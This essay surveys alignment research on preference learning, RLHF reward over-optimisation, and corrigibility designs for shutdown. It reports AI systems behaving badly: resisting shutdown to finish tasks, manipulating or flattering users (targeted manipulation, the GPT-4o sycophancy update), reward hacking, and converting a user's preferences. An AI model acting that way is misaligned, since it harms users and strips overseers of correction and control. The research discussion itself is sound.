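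Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process that people can modify while the machine is running "will almost certainly be riggable". This is awkward for Russell, who sees the flow of information during operation as the main advantage of his model. To protect that flow from rigging, designers have to specify much in advance, including what counts as asking and whom the machine should ask.

### Eight ways to serve a changing person

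Carroll and colleagues study preferences that the machine really can change. Their model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has states s, actions a and a reward function R_θ for each possible condition θ of the person, which covers moods and beliefs as well as preferences. The main change is in the transition rule:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after the machine takes action a. The paper assumes that the machine knows every R_θ and how the person would respond to every action, so none of the problems it finds arise because the machine lacks this information.

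Its main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them makes him a believer, who values being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system scores each day by Bob's preferences at the time, doing nothing for three days yields 30 and showing him conspiracy theories each day yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. The original Bob would score those three days of conspiracy theories at −300, and the believer would score them at 300.

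Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment (*real-time reward*) | The machine converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| The person's at the end (*final reward*) | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person's at the start (*initial reward*) | It locks in those preferences, or makes the person miserable in their name |
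| Those the person would have had without the machine (*natural shifts*) | It can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still influence them badly |
| The person's at each moment, provided the machine doesn't alter how they develop (*constrained real-time reward*) | It may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person's at the next step only (*myopic reward*) | It may still use clickbait, and is less capable |
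| Those the designers consider correct (*privileged reward*) | The designers have to choose, and the machine may still push the person away from them |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing (*ParetoUD*) | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Serving only a person's initial preferences can still require a machine to change them. This problem with initial reward is perhaps the least obvious, because the machine ignores later preferences and so seems to have no reason to influence them. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life if he had it. A machine that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even after he has come to dislike it and wants something else.

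Shortening the period over which a machine plans doesn't solve the problem either. A machine with a short horizon may have no time to benefit from changing someone, but it also ignores later harm, as when clickbait pleases readers today and makes them distrust the site next month. A longer horizon lets the machine account for that harm but also makes slow persuasion worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, a machine maximising real-time reward will always influence the person if the new preferences allow a higher average reward and the horizon is long enough.

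They also prove a result that supports the circularity objection. For any rule designers choose for scoring complete histories, including any of the first seven in the table, there is an ordinary decision problem with one unchanging reward function whose best policies are exactly those that are best under the rule. In this problem, the state includes the full history, and the only reward comes at the end and equals the history's score. Step 3 of the objection is therefore true even of machines that serve changing preferences.

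But the proof doesn't help designers choose the rule, and the paper's example of Diana suggests that no formula could. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once energised she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, yet a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

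Kanwal and Tran want designers to evaluate changes in preferences, for example by asking whether the person endorses the change on reflection and whether manipulation produced it. This might distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. It would also give the machine another fixed standard, which it might be able to exploit, because people's reflective judgements can also be influenced.

Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences are changing. That is a fair point about what is achievable, but a friend usually has less to gain from changing someone's tastes than a machine that maximises that person's satisfaction, and much less opportunity to do it.

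### Experiments with users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that training can produce this kind of influence. It describes a small chatbot trained to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later rated the chatbot more highly if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried the harmful thing.

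In another setting, only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their worst impulses. It learned to recognise these users and encourage them even when they made up 2% of the population, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Extra safety training and filters on the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable, and they call the smoking scenario unrealistic. Their results show what training can do with such feedback, but are weak evidence of how common such feedback is.

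Experiments show that people's preferences about AI shift. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of their original choice. In a separate 28-day study with 981 participants, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal.

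Some of this may be ordinary learning. People who had talked to a chatbot rated AI's emotional support more highly than before, but they may have wanted a sympathetic listener all along and discovered that a chatbot could serve as one. A machine that observed only their choices couldn't distinguish a change in their tastes from a change in their beliefs.

That explanation fits less well with the results of *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). About 2,000 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but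 by the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, the relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future, with no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

People therefore wanted more of something they were enjoying less. A machine told to satisfy their preferences would have to choose between giving them what they wanted and what they enjoyed. An AI can also influence preferences by changing how people feel about the alternatives, as in the three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

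Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues rewarded a model for changing anyone's preferences. Their participants' preferences changed anyway, so a machine that earned more reward by changing them could probably do so.

### Whether continued updating escapes the objection

A defender of preference learning could reply that if a machine keeps updating, it never acquires a fixed objective in any sense that matters. This reply holds only if people can change the machine's objective however long it has been running, and if the machine doesn't control what the objective becomes.

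The machine with King Midas's envelope fails because it stops updating once it has read the paper inside. A machine that serves people's preferences as they were on its first day has the same fault, although it may take much longer to finish learning them.

The system that converts Bob has the opposite fault. It could update every day for the rest of his life and accurately record what he wanted each time. But once converted, Bob asks for more conspiracy theories, so new feedback only confirms what the system is already doing. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodically retraining a system may fail to undo this kind of lock-in for the same reason.

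One criterion that meets both conditions is what the owner would want by now if the robot had never started work. This changes from year to year, but the robot can't influence it. However, the real owner's preferences drift away from the imagined owner's, so after enough years the robot would be serving preferences that its real owner doesn't have. If the real owner has come to love roses because the robot grew some, the robot has to disregard that, and everything else the owner does becomes poorer evidence of what the imagined owner would want.

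Armstrong's 2015 paper has a different solution, which removes the machine's reason to control the update. Take the household robot whose designers left out the neighbours. Suppose it expects to score 8 under the old criterion and 5 under the new one. When the designers make the change, they also add a constant 3 to its score. In general, if u is the old utility function and v the new one, the machine switches from u to:

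v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u without the change)

The robot's expected value is 8 whether or not its criterion changes, so it gains nothing by preventing the change, hastening it or influencing what the new criterion contains. Armstrong proves that such a robot acts only on its original criterion, u, before the switch and only on the new one, v, afterwards. It therefore accepts a change to the criterion itself, which it had no reason to do when it was merely uncertain about preferences.

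The circularity objection doesn't apply to this robot, because no single standard governs everything it does. But by Petersen's account of learning, the robot hasn't learned a better goal, because it has no standard for judging the new criterion better than the old one. The people who send the update must make that judgement.

Armstrong acknowledges that indifference has drawbacks. Before the switch, the robot would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. It also has no reason to keep the update mechanism working, so if it needed copper, it might use the wire that carries the designers' signal.

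## Preference learning in systems built so far

Most of the machines in this debate, including Armstrong's indifferent robot, exist only as formulas. But developers have trained widely used chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so researchers can study what happens when real systems learn an objective from people and then pursue it.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. In the first, a language model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.

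In the second step, they train another network, the *reward model*, to give each response a score R that would explain the choices. They usually assume that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B is:

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

A response that leads by 1 point should therefore win 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points 88%. This formula is the method's human model, and it assumes that people, like the fallible owner in the off-switch game, make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

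In the third step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average of:

R(response) − β × log(p_now / p_start)

Here p_start is the probability the language model assigned to the response before this step began, and p_now is the probability it assigns now. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers include this term because the reward model was trained on the original model's responses and may score unfamiliar ones very inaccurately.

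The reward model R is frozen throughout the third step, so during that step the language model's training follows the standard model with a learned objective. That objective has three of the four properties that "fixed" can refer to: it doesn't change, the algorithm takes it as given, and it would stay the same if the raters changed their minds. It lacks the fourth because no designer wrote it out. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed this division as a research direction: learn a reward function from the user, then optimise it.

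The score also discards most of the information about uncertainty in the raters' choices. Suppose that 60% of raters want summaries as bullet points and 40% want prose. The reward model can fit their choices by scoring bullet points about 0.41 higher than prose. It would learn the same gap if every rater slightly preferred bullet points and chose with some randomness, picking them 60% of the time. Training favours bullet points in both cases. It encourages the language model to ask which format a user wants only if the raters rated such questions highly.

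### What optimising a frozen reward does

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a useful score can become harmful. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, and gives the first two with a probability of 49% each and the third with a probability of 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but suppose the reward model overrates the third and scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

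Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimisation:

| | Share of the overrated answer | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because the reward model ranks the two common answers correctly. Strong optimisation finds the rare answer that it gets wrong.

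In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the same rise and fall in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its choices. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call the decline *over-optimisation*.

More recent work asks how much the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average improvement in true reward can't exceed:

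σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K measures how far training may move the model from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the true quality of responses, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit depends on the smaller of K and the logarithm, so extra optimisation soon stops being worthwhile unless the developers also collect more data. More data also helps slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 38%. In experiments with a large gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form fitted the results closely.

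Training can exploit mundane errors in a reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation across model sizes and alignment methods, and lists long-windedness, flattering agreement and made-up reasoning among its forms.

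These results show that a learned objective can have the standard model's first fault. They are weaker evidence against Russell's proposal, because this kind of training is reward learning, in which optimisation starts only after the learning has finished.

### Who does the updating

Many developers repeat the three steps, collecting comparisons of the latest model's responses, retraining the reward model and optimising again. The objective then changes from round to round, which looks more like the continuing flow of information that Russell wants.

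Wolf and colleagues tested four such rounds on a small language model, again with a gold reward model in place of people. With only one round, strong optimisation eventually pushed the gold score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive under equally strong optimisation, as long as each round restarted from the original language model. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked best. But the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. When a round continued from a model that had already over-optimised, that over-optimisation was hard to reverse.

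Retraining can even reinforce the error. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that developers retrain the reward model on the language model's responses, yet standard training treats the reward model as fixed within each round. The language model exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting responses can entrench those blind spots. In small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

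Their remedy is to account during training for how a model's current responses will change its later scores. This prevented the collapse in simulations and gave better results with a small language model, but it assumes that the feedback is accurate. If a model could fool its raters, accounting for later scores might reward it for doing so, much as planning ahead made it worthwhile to convert Bob.

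In all these designs the developers decide when to gather new evidence and what to do with it. Like the pie-baking robot that alternated between learning and acting, the language model has no reason to wait for the next round of learning. A failure at OpenAI in April 2025 illustrates this division of labour. The company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

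According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the users who tried it beforehand liked it, so OpenAI released it. Within days, staff decided its behaviour was unacceptable and restored the previous version.

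People corrected this system, and OpenAI reports no resistance from it. That is mildly reassuring about the third fault, but a chatbot that can't reach its own servers has little opportunity to resist. The correction also depended on staff overruling a measure of what users preferred. If the system had simply kept learning from thumbs-up ratings, it might have become more flattering.

### AssistanceZero

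Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and their colleagues built a system much closer to the theory. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game *Minecraft*, but only the person can see the blueprint.

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds air or one of nine other kinds of block. Both players receive +1 whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and −1 whenever either does so incorrectly. The blueprint corresponds to θ, the hidden parameter in an assistance game. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier studies of assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals.

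The assistant's neural network estimates the probability of each kind of block at each location, which takes 11,000 numbers, because no computer could store a separate probability for each blueprint. If it estimates a 70% chance that a wooden block belongs somewhere, placing one has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant does better to leave the space alone and keep watching the person.

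This shortcut loses some information. A roof that is equally likely to be all wood or all stone gets the same numbers as one in which each block's material is decided by a separate coin toss. The network partly makes up for this by re-estimating from the whole history after every move. Once the person has placed a few wooden roof blocks, it can predict wood for the rest.

The training algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends the chess program AlphaZero, which plans by simulating sequences of moves but must be given the rules and the winning condition. AssistanceZero also predicts what the person will do next and what the blueprint contains, and uses both predictions in its simulations. It recalculates these predictions during each simulated sequence, so it can plan for them to change, as the painting robot did when it phoned the owner.

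The human model came from 18 recorded building sessions with five people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models and chose one that combined imitation of these people with planning. Models based on the assumption that people act almost perfectly were bad at predicting their moves and built much faster than they did.

The first approach was PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm with no separate step for predicting the goal. Most of the basic version's early attempts to place a block were wrong, so it learned to do very little and built essentially none of the house. After several improvements it built about 7%, while AssistanceZero built 27% with the same simulated person.

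They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on the way developers train language models. One learned to predict what a person would do next, and the other also learned to imitate an expert human assistant. These are the results with the chosen human model:

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
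| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had an advantage here because it had trained with the same simulated person, so the study with real people is more informative. Each of 16 participants built one house five times, first for practice and then alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They didn't know which assistant they had. On average, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

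Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to correction. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke a single block, it removed the others at that height. Its reward function was fixed throughout, so this is a small-scale counterexample to the claim that a machine with a fixed objective has no reason to accept correction.

It provides less evidence about more serious kinds of correction. The person could not switch the assistant off or replace its reward function, and the preferences were complete, unchanging and displayed on the screen. During training, the program could also score every block against the right answer, but nobody has such an answer for what a person wants from life.

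The study doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF either, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't include an RLHF assistant. In RLHF, raters normally compare single responses, and the researchers thought raters would struggle to judge whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up.

One proposal for language models is a game in which one model plays a user with a written task, the assistant tries to help, and another model that has read the task judges the result. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low score from the judge. The plan seems promising, but the judge would be another fixed evaluator, and the assistant might learn to exploit its mistakes, as happens with reward models.

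*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives a guarantee measured against about 63% of what the best joint policies would achieve, and proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, so particular games may be much easier.

### Adding uncertainty around a language model

Developers can also put the uncertainty in a program that surrounds a language model. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the bother of asking.

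In one test, the assistant planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In another test, REVOIR relied less on questions when users could correct a wrong answer.

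REVOIR shows that a system built from current language models can keep the reason to ask, though its designers added that reason explicitly. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let ordinary reasoning models decide whether to ask, the models generally sought fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. They seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to the question as they had interpreted it.

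### Whether trained networks carry the uncertainty themselves

Shah describes the ideal assistant but leaves open how developers could produce one. He points out that training a neural network amounts to searching for a program that does well on the training examples. Many different programs might do equally well. Some might estimate how likely the user is to want different things and act on those estimates, while others might rely on habits that happen to please raters. Rewarding helpfulness doesn't determine which kind the search will find.

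In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user's preference was settled, became doubtful or changed. For example, a woman says she likes savoury food, later mentions exploring bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy something sweet. When a preference was settled, human judges chose the reply that acted on it directly 90% of the time. When it was doubtful, they did so only 8.5% of the time and mostly preferred replies that asked, checked or offered options.

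When eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote their own replies, judges found their approach acceptable 83% of the time for settled preferences. The rate was only 37% for doubtful preferences and 48% for changed ones, usually because the models kept acting on the old preference. But when the models only had to choose among four replies, two of which were acceptable, they picked an acceptable one more than 80% of the time for all three kinds of preference.

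Dey and colleagues then examined the internal activity of four smaller models. A simple classifier could identify from this activity, with about 80% accuracy, whether the preference was settled, doubtful or changed, compared with 33% for guessing. But removing or amplifying this signal barely changed the models' replies. The models seem to have contained information about how reliable a preference was without using it dependably.

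That fits Shah's argument, though a label with three values is much cruder than a probability distribution over utility functions, and the relevant reasoning could be elsewhere in the network. The gap also doesn't look permanent. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable approaches in these four models from 48% to 55.5%. Rewarding them for internally representing the approach people prefer in each condition raised it to 65.5%.

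Shah thinks some critics go too far in dismissing assistance games as irrelevant to modern AI. Russell was arguing against hand-coded reward functions, and training on feedback has since changed that practice dramatically. Researchers at Russell's centre did much of the early work. Shah also considers it a successful prediction that today's chatbots behave rather like assistants, although he doubts that research on assistance games did much to cause this.

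People no longer write the objective themselves, but they still choose and weight the evidence for it. OpenAI's staff, for example, decide which reward signals to use and how much weight each one gets, and they consider whether responses comply with a code of conduct that the company wrote. The GPT-4o update shows that people can get these choices wrong, just as they can when writing an objective.

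Dewey's value learner has a fixed objective by design, but it is only a hypothesis that training gives a chatbot one. The training algorithm adjusted the chatbot's network to maximise reward on the developers' prompts, but the resulting network may have no stable objective. If so, neither the circularity objection nor Russell's reply describes it well.

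## Designs that do not rely on uncertainty about preferences

Developers want a chatbot to stop when people tell it to, whether or not training gives it a stable objective. In an assistance game, the machine stops because it expects people to know something it doesn't, so it has less reason to stop as it learns. Several researchers have proposed machines that would accept correction no matter how much they knew. The circularity objection also applies to these designs if they only replace one harmful fixed objective with another.

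### Ranking correction above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from five conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The machine must shut down when asked, must not stop people from asking, must not try to bring about its own shutdown, must build only successors that also accept shutdown, and must otherwise get on with its task. Nayebi's machine maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, whose weights get smaller from left to right:

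- U₁, deference, is +1 if the machine proposes an action and waits for permission, and −1 if it acts without waiting or switches itself off.
- U₂, switch access, falls below 0 if the machine changes how likely the off switch is to work.
- U₃, truthfulness, is +1 if everything the machine has said is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution, falls from 0 towards −1 the more the machine's action affects how achievable a range of other goals would be.
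- U₅ is the value of the task, which lies between −B and B.

Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Acting without permission changes U₁ from +1 to −1, which loses 146 points. Even if acting raised truthfulness, caution and the task from their worst scores to their best, it would gain only 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 points. It can't gain any for switch access, because waiting already gets the best possible score there. The machine therefore waits regardless of how sure it is that the action is good and how often the human makes mistakes, both of which affected the gardening robot's willingness to defer.

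Nayebi's machine has a fixed objective, because the weighted sum is one unchanging utility function. Step 3 of the objection is therefore true of it, but premise 4 is false for shutdown. Nayebi puts more emphasis on keeping the five parts separate. He proves that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind, where the machine can tamper with its own rewards and some catastrophes earn a positive reward. But his five parts also add up to a single number. Keeping them separate probably helps engineers, who can train and test each part by itself, but the switch is safe because the total includes a large enough term for deference.

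The ranking does little about the first fault, pursuing a wrong objective. Nayebi proves that a corrigible machine can still leave people worse off, since it may propose something harmful and the human may approve it. To show that people benefit on average, he has to assume that the human vetoes every proposal they expect to be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down is harmless on average. The machine asks before it acts, and would do so even if the answer could teach it nothing.

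Always waiting can lower the average payoff, as in Garber and colleagues' file-deleting example, where the best policy sometimes bypassed the switch and averaged 7/4. Nayebi's assistant can also send messages. If the assistant in the file-deleting example truthfully reported which kind of code it had, the person could allow only the two good combinations out of four, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Waiting is then better, at least while the assistant can explain what it knows in terms the person understands.

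Keeping a ranking intact over time is harder. A machine that adds up its utility over many rounds may do best to break a rule today to score higher later. Nayebi's theorem for longer games excludes this by requiring each safety margin to exceed anything the machine could gain in later rounds. One of these margins can't be larger than α₄. The possible later gain is 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Since α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, this gain is more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), so the theorem applies only if γ is below 1/9. Such a machine gives each round less than a ninth of the weight of the one before, so it hardly plans ahead. Larger weights don't help, because they increase the possible gain along with the margins.

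### Absolute priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an order to shut down should infinitely outweigh the task. If a robot's utility is the value of its task plus a separate value for being on or off, it ignores orders to shut down when it values being on enough, and shuts down unasked when it values being off enough. Designers can avoid both problems by making the separate value depend on the order, for example by giving the robot 100 points for obeying. But the robot would still disobey if its task were worth more than 100 points.

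Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the order *lexical priority*. The robot compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only if they tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only if their first letters match. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, which means that no amount of one good can make up for a loss of the other. Nayebi can use finite weights because he caps the value of the task.

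Absolute priority causes a problem if designers define the top rank too finely. A robot that compared options by the exact probability that it would obey every future order would almost never find two options tied, so its task would hardly ever affect its choice. It might refuse to carry a watering can past its own switch because of a one-in-a-billion chance that water would splash the switch. Designers can avoid this with a coarser test, such as whether the robot is disobeying an order now. They also have to decide whose orders count, or a self-driving car will stop on the motorway when a toddler in the back seat tells it to.

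Microsoft has drafted a similar ranking. Microsoft AI published its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026, and it is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Models must never resist correction or shutdown, and any breach counts as falling short (Ifeng Tech, *微软公布AI控制行为准则*, 2026, relaying a Reuters story). The draft also bars them from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026).

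Nayebi's design builds the ranking into the arithmetic, but a model has to learn Microsoft's ranking through training, and it may not learn what its developers wrote down. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned language models that starting the next task would lead to their shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish their tasks. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it came from the user, even though developers' instructions in the system prompt are supposed to take precedence over the user's. Those are 2025 models, and training on an explicit code might work better than a prompt, but the result is a good reason to test whether a model has learned the ranking.

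### No preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley's theorem concerns a machine that prefers what would happen if nobody pressed its off switch. He has also proposed training machines that lack this preference. Such a machine has preferences between runs of the same length, so it would rather plant ten flower beds by evening than nine. It has no preference between runs of different lengths.

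This can't be ordinary indifference. Suppose the gardening robot were indifferent between a run that ends at noon with four beds planted and one that ends in the evening with ten, and also between the same noon run and an evening run with nine. By the usual rules of consistency, it would then be indifferent between ten beds and nine, and would have no reason to garden well.

Thornley relies instead on a *preferential gap*. Someone in Raiffa's position might have no preference between Harvard and Columbia, and still have none after Harvard adds $100 to the salary. If they had been indifferent, the extra $100 would have made them prefer Harvard. Preferences with gaps like this are *incomplete*.

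To see how a gap protects the switch, suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner will switch the robot off at noon. The robot could spend an hour reducing that chance to 10%, but it would then have time for one fewer bed, no matter when it stops.

| | Run ends at noon | Run ends in the evening | Expected number of beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Spends the hour | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

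A robot that maximised the expected number of beds would spend the hour on the switch. Thornley's robot compares its options separately for each run length. Four beds are better than three if it stops at noon, and ten are better than nine if it continues until evening, so it leaves the switch alone. The second row has a higher average only because it makes the long run more likely, which doesn't affect this robot's choice.

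No utility function can represent these preferences, because a utility function ranks every pair of runs or declares a tie. Step 3 of the circularity objection is therefore false for Thornley's machine, except in the loose sense of "maximises" that also applies to dishwashers. The machine's preferences never change, but it doesn't pursue any single quantity.

The traditional objection to incomplete preferences is that they make an agent exploitable. Someone could offer to swap the robot's plan for ten beds by evening for a plan for four by noon, and then swap that for nine by evening. The robot has no preference against either swap, but it ends up with a plan it ranks below its original one. It can avoid this by refusing any option it ranks below one it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that rational agents needn't maximise expected utility, and that designers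 can build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally.

Thornley's design deals with little besides shutdown. A robot that has learned to plant the wrong flowers plants them in runs of every length, and the gap gives it no new reason to ask its owner. People who want to change its objective should switch it off first, because it may have the usual reason to resist the change while it is running. The gap also gives the robot no reason to leave the switch alone if interfering would take no time or resources. If a breakdown counts as the end of a run, the same table applies, and the robot won't spend an hour on maintenance to prevent one.

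Designers would also have to train a machine to have the gap. Thornley and colleagues have done this with small agents in simple grid worlds by reducing the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same run length. Their results don't show whether the method works for much more capable systems.

Benavoli and colleagues consider humans whose preferences are incomplete. People who rate chatbot responses usually have to pick one of two, even if they find the two incomparable. If a rater picks one today and the other tomorrow, a machine that assumes her preferences are complete will infer that she makes mistakes, which makes it less likely to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the machine to allow for incomparable options, remain uncertain about what people want, and give shutdown lexical priority. Uncertainty still gives the machine a reason to consult people about the task,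 but its acceptance of shutdown no longer depends on that uncertainty.

### Choosing the action a person would approve of

Paul Christiano suggested another kind of machine in *Approval-Directed Agents* (2014). The machine estimates how highly a particular person would rate each available action after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Suppose the gardening robot's owner would, on reflection, give 5 out of 10 to planting flowers straight away, 8 to asking first, and 1 to avoiding the off switch and then planting exactly the right thing. The robot asks first because the owner would rate that action highest. Like the robot in Yudkowsky's argument, it may predict that avoiding the switch would lead to a better garden, but a better garden affects its choice only if it changes how the owner would rate the action.

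"Take the action this person would rate highest" is a fixed rule, and a machine that follows it maximises that person's rating with each action. But the machine isn't trying to bring about any particular future, so it has no reason of its own to preserve the rule. If designers want to replace the rule, the machine helps them as long as the person whose ratings count would approve. Dewey's value learner, by contrast, had a reason to prevent any change to its criterion. The choice of rater is therefore important, because if the ratings come from an owner who doesn't care about the neighbours, the machine may obstruct designers who want to take the neighbours into account.

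The machine's judgement about actions can be no better than the rater's. A Go program built this way would reject a brilliant move if its rater would still think it a blunder after long study. Christiano proposes letting the rater use the machine's help when evaluating an action, so that the two improve together. This could work if the help is honest, but a mistake in the help could affect every later rating.

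The first fault can also recur in the ratings, because strong optimisation tends to find actions that the rater overrates, as it does with reward models. Christiano's machine has less opportunity to change the rater, because it uses the rating the person would give on reflection rather than one they give after the action has taken effect. But an action could still score well because its description is persuasive.

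### Norms and reasons instead of preferences

None of these designs settles what a machine should aim for when nobody is correcting it. Russell's answer is that it should satisfy people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that it is unclear what this requires when someone's preferences change over time or conflict across contexts. It proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would aim to be a good assistant.

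In the earlier example, a woman gave her assistant conflicting instructions about unhealthy food. A machine that maximises her preferences has to work out which instruction reflects her real preference. A good human assistant might remind her of what she said before and then order the food if she insisted, because the decision is hers. This standard comes from the role of an assistant, and applying it does not require calculating her total satisfaction. Negotiation could also fill gaps that a single owner would leave, since neighbours with a say in the standards for household robots would be unlikely to overlook their own interests.

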